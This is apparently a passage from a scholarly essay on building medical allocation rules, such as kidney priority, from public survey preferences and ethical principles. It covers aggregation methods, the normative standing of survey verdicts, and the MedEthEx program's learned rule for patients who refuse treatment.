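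This comparison favours the new program because it scores all three versions by the drawn weights, which only the new one uses. A bell curve also puts most people near the average, so it would misdescribe a population split into two camps. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with a few separate models, which could represent such camps, but they did not build that version.

### A narrow majority against a strong minority

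Voting and averaging can produce opposite rules from the same opinions. Suppose 100 people compare a younger patient who has just joined the waiting list with an older one who has waited eight years. Sixty narrowly favour the younger patient and 40 strongly favour the older one. In a logistic model, suppose the younger patient scores 0.5 higher than the older one for each of the 60, and 2 lower for each of the 40. A majority vote then favours the younger patient, but averaging favours the older one, because the younger patient scores 0.5 lower on average.

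| Method | Calculation | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of individual models | 60 votes to 40 | Younger patient |
| Average of individual scores | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.5 | Older patient |
| One model of all the answers pooled | 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 12% = 42% for the younger patient | Older patient |

The percentages in the last row come from the logistic formula. Someone with a difference of +0.5 picks the younger patient only 62% of the time, and someone with −2 does so 12% of the time. If all 100 people always gave their usual answer, the pooled model would favour the younger patient.

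These scores, like those in the exchange study, reflect how consistently people answer, so a stubborn person has more influence than one who sees merit on both sides. This weakens the argument that strong feelings should count for more because the 60 give up little and the 40 would give up a lot. If a designer rescales the scores to give everyone equal influence, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which again favours the younger patient.

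Noothigattu and colleagues tested their summary model against a fuller vote on 3,000 cases. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. However, the fuller vote also took account of how consistent each person was, splitting a hesitant person's vote between the options, so the older patient in this example would win that vote too. The test therefore doesn't measure how often averaging would give a different result from an ordinary majority vote.

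### How the same people can lose every time

A hospital would apply its rule to thousands of patients, so the same people could be outvoted every time. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that under majority voting, a fixed 51% of voters who always agree will decide every case.

Averaging looks like a compromise, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it also gives minorities less than their share. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another, and picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more the groups disagree. The average points somewhere between them, and

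minority's share of disputed cases = (angle from the majority to the average) ÷ (angle from the majority to the minority).

Suppose the minority is 40% of the population and the arrows are at right angles. The average arrow then lies 33.7° from the majority's, so the minority wins 33.7 ÷ 90, or 37%, of the disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, its share drops to 26%. A minority of 20% would win 6% at that angle.

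People can make this worse by exaggerating. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can overstate its position by just enough to pull the average to where it wants it. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Anonymous survey respondents have little reason to exaggerate and don't know enough about other people's answers to do it effectively. Patient organisations and hospitals consulted about a real rule might have both the motive and the information.

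### Lotteries, thresholds and proportional rules

Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group gives the same weight, the median is the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

A lottery over people does better on both counts. The designer draws one respondent at random and uses that person's weights, so a 40% minority has a 40% chance of prevailing and nobody gains by lying. Feffer and colleagues report the standard objections that this leaves too much to chance for a momentous decision and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Freedman's program weakens both objections by drawing again for each pair and using the weights only to choose between equally large sets of transplants. Two similar patients might still fare differently because of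 the draw.

With a threshold, a feature counts only if a large majority, such as two-thirds, wants it to. The 60% in the example would not be enough, so the hospital would use some default instead. This protects minorities from narrow majorities, but not from a consistent majority of 70%. The hospital would also have to justify its default. The Swiss respondents considered lotteries unfair, so even a seemingly neutral coin toss is open to objection, and a default of waiting time would give the kidney to the patient the minority prefers.

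Proportional rules guarantee that a minority wins some decisions. Under the rules that Chandak and colleagues study, if 40% of voters agree on every case, at least 40% of the decisions must go the way that some of them want. One of these rules adapts an idea Phragmén published in 1894. Each decision carries a load of 1, which its supporters share equally, and the next decision goes to the side whose members would have the lower total load. With camps of 60 and 40 voters, the larger camp wins first, and each of its members takes on a load of 1/60. A second win would raise that to 2/60, which is more than the 1/40 that each member of the smaller camp would carry, so the smaller camp wins next. After ten decisions, the larger camp has won six and the smaller camp four.

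Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on Moral Machine data by fitting a model to each country and letting the countries vote. Unless the countries had similar preferences, the outcomes satisfied them much more equally than a single combined model did.

In a hospital, though, a patient could miss out on a kidney because the other camp had won the previous decision. Applying proportionality to the parts of the rule would be better. Chandak and colleagues suggest this for coalition governments, where each party gets its way on some issues in a shared programme. A transplant committee could vote in the same way on whether to count age, waiting time and past drinking, then apply the resulting rule to every patient. This works less well when issues depend on each other, as age and life expectancy do.

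### Whether a combined preference is a fair one

Rogowski and John doubt that a health system can determine what is fair by averaging preferences. They write about which treatments public insurance should cover, but their objections also apply to allocating kidneys. An average may match nobody's view, just as the −0.5 in the example matches neither camp's, and it can hide the views of small minorities. They also think it is a mistake to treat society as one person choosing what is best for itself, because a gain for some patients doesn't compensate the others. In their view, fairness in health care requires "agreement rather than aggregation", meaning rules that the people who live under them could consent to.

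Rogowski and John propose starting with a group of stakeholders and experts, who discuss the criteria and agree on their weights. Researchers then survey the population to see whether it would accept the result. They would compare the group's weights with the public's median, not its mean, and might require a match with the views of two-thirds of the population. If the results conflict, the group has to justify its choice. Rogowski and John admit that the approach still needs pilot studies, and that weak groups may consent to a bad deal because no deal would be worse.

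The best defence of combining judgements is that people may still disagree after talking, and the hospital needs a rule anyway. Rogowski and John's own check also combines preferences, using a median and a supermajority. A compromise that matches nobody's first choice is not always a bad one, if most people can live with it. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that a combined system may be morally better than any one person, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out.

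But, as with survey wording, averaging can't remove an error that most people share. If most respondents undervalue the lives of disabled patients, the combined weights will too. Combining preferences is therefore a poor way to decide whether disability should lower a patient's priority, though it is a reasonable way to decide how many years of waiting should offset ten years of age, once the people affected accept that both features may count.

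## Deciding when a survey verdict can be defended as a norm

Suppose a hospital surveys a representative sample of the public, checks that the answers are stable, combines them fairly, and finds that 70% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. The hospital now knows what most people think, but it can't use the survey to explain to the older patient why other people's opinions should decide who gets the kidney.

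### The missing premise

The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Anyone who argues that A ought to be chosen because most respondents chose it makes the same jump, since the majority can be wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point to small trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminated by race. They say policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

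To make the argument valid, somebody has to add a premise that connects people's verdicts to what ought to be done. There are four main candidates:

- People's verdicts are evidence of what is right.
- The public has a right to decide the matter, whether or not it decides well.
- A rule has to be acceptable to people, or it won't work.
- Moral principles leave the weights of different considerations open, and the public may fill them in.

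*Why Do You Ask?* (2025) gives a similar list of reasons for bioethicists to consult the public: moral guidance, procedural fairness, and adherence and social stability. It adds issue spotting, which needs no bridging premise from what people think to what is right. If a respondent mentions a consideration that the experts overlooked, the experts can assess it on its merits, however many people raised it.

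### Verdicts as evidence

Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, describe a modest version of the evidence premise, which they call parsimony. If the relevant people consistently make a moral judgement, that judgement has some weight, but other considerations can override it. On this view, a survey cannot settle a moral question by itself.

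The best-known argument for trusting a crowd further is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of 101 judges independently has a probability *p* of getting it right. The majority is correct if at least 51 judges are, and the probability of that is

P(majority correct) = the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*),

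where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. If *p* is 55%, about 56 judges will be right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the majority is correct about 84% of the time. With 1,001 judges, this rises above 99.9%. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is correct about 16% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

To use the theorem, a designer has to know whether people are right more often than wrong about the question. A hospital can measure how often radiologists spot cancer by comparing their readings with biopsies, but it has no such test for verdicts about who deserves a kidney. Savulescu and colleagues also list views that were once almost universal, such as the view that women should have a subordinate role. On those questions, a larger jury would have been more likely to reach the wrong answer.

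The judges must also make their errors independently. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on 60% of questions, but a prejudice they all share cuts this to 25% on the other 40%. Their average accuracy is still 55% (0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25%). But a majority of 101 judges is almost always right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is correct about 60% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent, and adding even a million judges would not improve this.

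A large majority can still reflect a shared prejudice. If each of the 763 people in the UK ventilator survey had independently been right 55% of the time, the majority would hardly ever have exceeded 61%. The actual majorities reached 93%, so something was moving most respondents in the same direction. Either a good reason that nearly everyone could see or a shared prejudice could produce these figures, so researchers have to look at why people answered as they did to find out which it was.

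The evidence premise therefore supports a presumption in favour of a widely held verdict, unless someone shows that a common distortion produced the verdict or that the majority overlooked an important reason.

### The right to decide

A public body might instead appeal to the people's authority. The political theorist Benjamin Gregg proposes treating bioethical questions as political decisions that cannot be "correct" but can be "procedurally legitimate". He thinks expert committees combined with deliberative democracy can produce such decisions. This would give a patient who loses out under a rule a reason to accept it even while thinking it mistaken.

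However, a survey can only inform the body that has the right to decide. It lacks the authority of a vote, because nobody tells the respondents that they are making law and most citizens never take part. Savulescu and colleagues say only that public support counts in a policy's favour, and that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public had a role in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. Earp and colleagues mention bans on voluntary assisted dying in the United States, the UK and Australia that large majorities opposed.

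A referendum would provide a real mandate, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that it would serve health policy badly, because its coarse result would leave out people's reasons and the conditions they would attach. Their example is whether patients' responsibility for their own ill health should affect their treatment.

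Even a properly elected majority can't decide everything. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* warns that simple majority votes on health priorities could infringe rights, and the law already forbids the use of some features. *Maintaining the Divide* argues that the public should be central to decisions about values but largely excluded from inquiries into policy-relevant facts. For example, a majority may have a say in how much a transplant's expected lifespan should count, but not in the estimate of that lifespan.

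### Rules that people will accept

Ignoring public opinion can backfire. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* gives the example of officials who destroyed millions of newborn babies' blood samples after failing to consider the public's views. Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023), in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, connect this kind of concern to what the philosopher John Rawls called stability, a principle's ability to generate its own voluntary support over time. If citizens reject the principles behind a health system, they may become less willing to pay taxes for it, and staff less willing to work in it. An organ programme could also lose donors.

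This premise supports rejecting rules that would fail in practice, but it doesn't identify the best of the remaining rules. The usual survey questions don't even show which rules would fail, because people may approve of a rule without being willing to live under it. Savulescu and colleagues cite earlier work by the Moral Machine group in which 76% of participants preferred driverless cars to save the most lives. When asked how likely they were to buy one, the same people gave a median of 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice its passengers, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. People may also put up with a hospital's kidney rule even if they would have chosen a different one. To learn whether people would accept a rule, researchers have to ask them directly, with questions such as "Would you still register as a donor if the hospital used this rule?"

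Acceptance can also change. Savulescu and colleagues would accept governments using incentives, or even coercion, to get people to use more ethical cars. If people accept a rule only because it panders to a prejudice, a hospital has a reason to try to change their minds before adopting it.

### Weights that the principles leave open

Because the four principles have no fixed ranking, they don't settle how much one feature of a patient should count against another. If several answers are reasonable and the hospital needs one, the public's answer seems a natural choice. In *Public reason, bioethics and public policy*, Fleck describes a similar arrangement for a liberal society, in which norms that citizens of different outlooks can share set the limits, and ordinary democratic deliberation deals with the reasonable disagreement that remains.

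Gustavsson and Lindblom object to a similar idea, using public values to break ties between equally justified allocations. If public values already helped to justify the allocation principles, using them again counts them twice. Supporters of the idea must also explain why agreement with the public matters. If their reason is democratic, it seems odd to use public values only to break ties.

A designer can largely avoid double counting by using the survey to answer separate questions, such as whether waiting time should count at all and how much it should count against age. The second objection is harder to answer. I think it shows that the premise that the weights are open isn't enough to justify using the public's answers, because a committee or a lottery could also set the weights. A hospital that chooses the public must also appeal to the public's right to decide or to the need for acceptance.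 Relying on either reason is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the public is choosing among answers that are all defensible.

This premise is the most useful for designing a medical rule because it supports using the numerical weights that choice surveys produce. But it applies only to features whose inclusion in the rule has already been justified. It also fails if the public's weights fall outside the reasonable range, for example by giving prognosis so much weight that some groups of patients would never be treated.

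### Discrediting intuitions by their causes

If verdicts are evidence, knowing what caused them should help show which ones to trust. In philosophy, a debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining its origin.

The most discussed example is a pair of trolley problems. Most people would pull a lever to divert the trolley, but most would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although either act would kill one person to save five. In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered both kinds of dilemma, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. Greene later argued that an emotional reaction drives the refusal to push, that this reaction is a response to physical closeness, and that closeness has no moral importance. If so, the refusal is poor evidence that pushing is wrong.

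The philosopher Peter Singer added an evolutionary explanation in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Our ancestors could kill only at close range, so they evolved an aversion to shoving people but not to pulling levers. Singer concluded that we should not trust this aversion, because it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. The conclusion depends on the premise that closeness is morally irrelevant, which no scan can establish. Someone has to judge that by moral reflection, using the same kind of intuition that is under suspicion. Berker also argued that an appeal to evolutionary origins threatens consequentialism too, because evolution presumably shaped the intuitions behind it as well. Singer holds that the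 judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason and not from an evolved reaction, but that claim needs its own defence. Greene has since accepted that a debunking argument always needs a moral premise. He still thinks psychology is useful, because it can reveal that a judgement depends on something that nearly everyone, on reflection, would call irrelevant.

Greene's narrower claim is enough for many survey problems. If respondents favour a patient described as having a "70% chance of survival" but not one described as having a "30% chance of death", nobody will defend the difference, and the designer can discount it. An experiment can also show that age drives people's verdicts, but that finding doesn't discredit the verdicts, because whether age should matter is what people disagree about.

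Singer once wrote that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". Savulescu and colleagues quote this and reply that many ethical theories, arguably all, also rest on intuitions, but those of a handful of philosophers. They argue that discarding the public's intuitions while keeping the philosophers' would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

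### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Designers can also try to correct verdicts instead of discarding them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take their model of idealisation from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that Americans knew too little about the death penalty for their support to count for much, and that they would reject it if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say a study published in 1976 confirmed this, and they want to find out in the same way what better-informed people would say about allocating kidneys.

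They suggest an experiment for each source of error:

- To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers give different groups no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot, and see how far the verdicts move.
- To measure confusion, they describe patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a feature matters to someone only when there are nine, the person may have been overwhelmed.
- To reduce bias, they leave out features such as race and religion. Since a postcode can reveal race, they also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients get kidneys equally often.

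A program could then predict what each respondent would have said without these errors. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg stress that the standards are people's own, since nearly everyone agrees that ignorance and prejudice make a judgement worse. They haven't run all of these experiments, and they admit that it is hard to distinguish confusion from a reasonable view that a feature's importance depends on context.

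Verdicts can also depend on which facts respondents are given. A designer could tell them that heavy drinking often runs in families, or that some patients start drinking again after a transplant. Both facts are relevant, but they tend to support opposite verdicts, so a designer who provides only one will get "informed" verdicts that largely reflect that choice. People on both sides of the dispute should therefore agree on the briefing before anyone answers.

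Overruling people based on what a model predicts they would think is also somewhat presumptuous. *Respectful Debiasing in Democratic Deliberation* considers three gentler options. Researchers can improve the survey conditions and accept whatever people then say. They can tell particular people that they may be biased and let them decide whether to reconsider. Or they can ask the public what counts as bias and apply those standards to its answers.

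Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, take the first approach. Participants answer a survey, read the arguments on each side, spend a long weekend in small moderated groups, and answer the survey again. According to Gustavsson and Lindblom, participants become better informed and their views stop fluctuating at random. The answers come from real people, which makes them easier to defend than a prediction. But the groups are small, and not everybody can give up a weekend.

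### Reflective equilibrium

A well-informed, careful person can still be wrong, so many philosophers also ask how a judgement fits with everything else the person believes. Rawls set out an early version of this idea in 1951 and later called the goal reflective equilibrium. The person starts from considered judgements, which are verdicts they hold confidently, with knowledge of the relevant facts, and not mainly out of self-interest or prejudice. They then look for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either, and they keep adjusting both until the principles and judgements support each other.

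The philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow equilibrium, which contains only judgements and principles, from a wide one, which also includes background theories, such as theories of human psychology. These theories should give the principles some support that is independent of the judgements. Without that support, a person could make a set of prejudices coherent by finding principles to match.

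Gustavsson and Lindblom describe a case in which philosophers used survey results to choose between principles. Suppose Jack is equally likely to develop a condition that leaves him slightly impaired or one that leaves him very severely impaired. He must take one of two drugs before he knows which condition he will develop. The first would prevent the slight impairment entirely, and the second would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one. Surveys suggest that people are indifferent between the drugs. But if half of a group will develop each condition, and there is only enough money to treat one half, people strongly prefer to help those who will be worse off. The philosophers Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that people must therefore care about how patients compare with one another. If people only gave priority to anyone in a very bad state, they would choose the second drug for Jack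 as well.

A survey verdict can be defended as a norm only if the respondents' answers are considered judgements. Gustavsson and Lindblom note that Chan and colleagues analysed their ventilator survey in a sophisticated way but took no steps to ensure that the answers were considered.

### From one person's equilibrium to a public rule

Reflective equilibrium was mainly a method for individuals, and people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles. Savulescu and colleagues adapted it for public policy. In their version, researchers first screen the survey data, excluding answers that depend on wording, order or mood, and check that the sample is representative and the respondents understood the question. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they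 would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.

Policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public then compare the surviving verdicts with the leading ethical theories. They look for policies that several theories support, partly because more people can then accept the justification. Unlike an individual seeking equilibrium, they don't try to settle which theory is true.

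Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine, using three theories. Utilitarians want to maximise wellbeing. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask what people would choose without knowing which person in the case they would be. Kantians hold that everyone's equal dignity rules out certain trade-offs.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
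| Save women before men | Reject | Reject | Reject | Drop it, however popular |
| Save more people | Accept | Accept | Reject | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Accept | Plausibly accept | Reject | Perhaps count only large age differences |
| Save people without disabilities | Depends on the facts | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Reject | More research and deliberation |

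This procedure works well when ethical theories largely agree about a popular verdict. It explains why a hospital may ignore a majority that favours women, and why it may save five people instead of one. It works less well when some theories support a popular verdict and others reject it, and Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for such cases. Verdicts about most contested features of patients divide the theories in this way. The result also depends on who lists the theories, since adding two more egalitarian theories to the table could change the outcome for age. Savulescu concedes in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

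Gustavsson and Lindblom object that Savulescu and colleagues treat theory and public opinion as separate sources of justification. In their account, justification comes only from making everything cohere, and a citizen's considered judgement counts in the same way as a philosopher's. Survey results could then lead people to revise the theories, whereas in the procedure for public policy the theories mostly stay fixed. Researchers are already using the collective method. A job advertisement posted by Bauer (2026) describes a national programme in Singapore, co-led by Savulescu, that covers AI as well as pandemics, precision medicine and healthy longevity.

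### The *Moral AI* proposal and its critics

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg build several of these filters into their hybrid method for kidneys. After people name the features, researchers merge duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. New respondents check the edited list, which produces separate groups of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. In early surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Nearly everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success, while mental health, criminal record and dependents were controversial. The researchers would then model each person's choices, correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias, and perhaps combine them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the result "artificial improved democracy".

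The book *Moral AI*, by Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, describes a similar five-step method: survey people's moral views, measure the weights of different considerations, idealise the preferences, aggregate them, and model moral decision-making.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely mainly on the premise that verdicts are evidence. They borrow the idea of an ideal observer, someone informed, rational and impartial, whose disapproval would be a good sign that an act is wrong. They don't claim that this disapproval makes the act wrong, and they accept that ideal observers might be mistaken.

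In *Computer programs for moral advice*, a 2026 summary of their critique, Lindblom and Gustavsson call the book's approach "highly plausible" but think there are better ways to build moral AI. They make three criticisms.

They argue first that the training data should consist of reasons instead of preferences. Two people may both choose the patient who rarely drinks, one because she expects the kidney to last longer and the other because he despises drinkers. Their choices look identical in the data, although only one of them has a reason worth building into a hospital's rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly answer this by saying that the features in their models correspond to people's reasons "at least sometimes". But that correspondence is unreliable. In the kidney experiments by Cousins and colleagues, models that gave different accounts of one person's reasoning predicted that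 person's choices about equally well.

Lindblom and Gustavsson also want a richer form of deliberation than ranking options. This is compatible with pairwise choices, since researchers could hold a deliberative poll first and ask for the choices afterwards. Varying the information that people receive is already a small step in that direction. The choices would still be needed, because a group may agree after discussion that age and waiting time both matter without settling how much weight a program should give to each.

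Their remaining criticism is that people may mistake a prediction for a judgement. When a colleague tells a surgeon that patient A should get the kidney, the surgeon can ask why, and the colleague can defend the view or withdraw it. When a program predicts that the surgeon would choose A if better informed, it makes a claim about the surgeon, which may be false and doesn't by itself justify giving A the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can answer that they want the prediction only to make the surgeon stop and think, which is sensible, but users may not limit it to that purpose. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that doctors, patients and ethics committees may assume that a tool trained on many past committee decisions has more authority than they do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg encourage this assumption by comparing their program to GPS,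 which drivers often trust over their own instincts.

Alternatively, the software could set out reasons. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of language models that works through 20 steps, recording where intuitions conflict with principles and which reasons support each option, so that a person can inspect and challenge them. This record is more useful than a bare prediction to an ethics committee that has time to deliberate. It is less useful to a surgeon who has to decide quickly, and a kidney exchange compares thousands of possible matches, too many for its staff to read a record for each.

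Lindblom and Gustavsson are right about what a model's output means and about the need for reasons when choosing which features to include. Their case against using preferences is weaker once the features are chosen and only their weights are undecided, because reasons alone rarely determine a numerical weight.

### The case of past drinking

Most people in the surveys described by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg thought that alcohol abuse before diagnosis should affect who gets a kidney. Respondents in the kidney exchange study also counted heavy drinking strongly against a patient. A designer who copied these verdicts would include alcohol use as a factor in the decision rule.

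Some respondents may have penalised drinkers because they expected worse results from the transplant, and others because they blamed drinkers for their illness. *Rationing elective surgery for smokers and obese patients* draws the same distinction between prognosis and responsibility. If the concern is prognosis, the rule should use a doctor's estimate of how long the transplant will last, which can include the effect of any damage from alcohol. A separate penalty for drinking would then count the same harm twice. A new survey could test which reason respondents had by telling them that both patients have the same prognosis, though some may not believe it.

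Any penalty that remained would probably reflect blame, which is harder to justify. The profiles in the exchange study described how much patients drank before diagnosis, not whether drinking had caused their kidney disease. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that nobody can be certain of the cause in an individual case. Levy (2019), in *Taking Responsibility for Responsibility*, argues that even a known cause wouldn't be enough to justify blame. Like other social goods, the capacity to make responsible choices and the circumstances in which people make them are unequally distributed. This explains much of why people make unhealthy choices. An idealised survey should give respondents this evidence and test whether the penalty shrinks. As far as I know, nobody has run that experiment for kidney allocation.

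It should also include the case for the other side. *Sharing Responsibility* sets Levy's argument beside one by Davies and Savulescu, who think a health system based on solidarity may, under certain conditions, penalise some people who are responsible for their poor health. It also reports a Norwegian survey that found strong support for personal responsibility alongside significant support for social responsibility. Better-informed respondents might therefore keep the penalty.

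Comparing the verdict with ethical theories doesn't settle the matter. Savulescu and colleagues note that utilitarians would care only about the consequences of penalising people, whereas contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* proposes a more specific test: whether the people who lose out could reasonably object to being held responsible. Someone who became dependent on alcohol as a teenager could object, and so could someone whose kidneys failed for an unrelated reason. The survey profiles don't distinguish either of them from a patient who couldn't.

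The other bridging premises don't support the verdict either. The public's right to decide is weakest when a majority wants to penalise an unpopular minority. There is no evidence that a transplant system would lose support by ignoring past drinking, and staff might resist a rule that counted it. The Norwegian clinicians interviewed for *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly* endorsed personal responsibility as a general principle but were reluctant to use it to set priorities. And the public can't set a feature's weight before its inclusion in the rule has been justified.

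On present evidence, a designer should give past drinking no weight of its own and let alcohol count only through its effect on prognosis. In the exchange study's model, a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy scores 0.089, while a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scores 0.038. Without the penalty for drinking, the younger patient's score rises to 0.291, which puts that patient ahead of the older one for a kidney. The older patient could fairly ask why, and the hospital could answer that it cannot show that the younger patient's drinking caused the illness, or that the younger patient was to blame for it.

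## Writing a rule from ethical principles and expert verdicts

The four principles come without a ranking. The methods described so far get one from the public, but designers can also ask ethicists. Two research teams have each trained a program on ethicists' answers to particular cases, so that it learns how to weigh the principles against one another. The older system, MedEthEx, covers one question about patients who refuse treatment, and its rule is only a few lines long. The newer one, METHAD, uses a network of weights to cover many types of clinical case.

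### One question about refusals

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx and a simpler earlier program, Jeremy. Jeremy rated the pleasure or displeasure an action could cause each person from −2 to 2, multiplied each rating by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 depending on how likely that effect was, and chose the action with the highest total. The team considered the theory behind Jeremy unacceptable because adding up pleasure can justify killing one person to save five. They turned to Ross's list of duties, which avoids that result but has no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, and built MedEthEx to try to supply one for medicine.

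The program deals with what a health worker should do when a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing treatment is never an option. Justice isn't relevant to this dilemma, so each action gets a score on the other three duties.

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
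| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm to the patient | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes, and the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, but the decision isn't fully autonomous |
| 0 | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither action would improve it | Not used |
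| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to cause severe preventable harm | The other action would have improved it significantly | Not used |

A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that are likely to change.

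A refusal can lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. The refused treatment could have brought no improvement in the patient's quality of life, a modest one or a significant one. The refusal can be fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them, taking the right answers from the team's own ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

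| Training case | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself that he is free of cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
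| 4. A patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

### How the program finds its rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. Case 1 becomes (−4, −4, +3) because accepting scores four points lower on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and three points higher on autonomy. Swapping the actions gives (+4, +4, −3), an example the rule must reject.

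A rule consists of minimum differences. The team's later work, Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, sets out the search in detail:

1. The program starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so that the rule prefers any action to any other.
2. It raises the minimums until the rule rejects all the swapped examples.
3. If the rule now also rejects some of the correct examples, the program adds another clause, which gives a second way for an action to win. It raises the minimums in that clause until it covers at least one of the missing examples and none of the swapped ones.
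4. It repeats this until the clauses together cover every correct example.

Because the minimums start low and rise only as far as they must, the program ends with one of the least specific rules that fit the cases, and a loose rule can also decide cases that nobody has entered. From the four training cases, MedEthEx learned to prefer one action to another if any of these clauses holds:

- It is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
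- It is no more than 1 point worse on nonmaleficence, 3 points worse on beneficence and 1 point worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 points better on beneficence and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.

The minimum of 3 in the top clause comes from the examples. The highest difference on autonomy among the four swapped examples is 2, so a minimum of 3 rejects them all without restricting the other two duties.

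For the patient who refuses the antibiotic, accepting is 3 points better on autonomy, which satisfies the top clause. No clause allows an option that is 3 points worse on autonomy, so trying again satisfies none of them. The program therefore advises the health worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die. If the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour, accepting scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2, so trying again is only 2 points worse on that duty. Trying again is also 4 points better on nonmaleficence, so it satisfies the third clause, and the program advises the health worker to try again.

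In plain words, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and would either cause the patient some harm or deprive them of a significant improvement in quality of life. Under this rule, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in the other 7. Anderson and colleagues point out that the rule gives more weight to harm than to lost benefit, as Ross does, although nobody had programmed that in.

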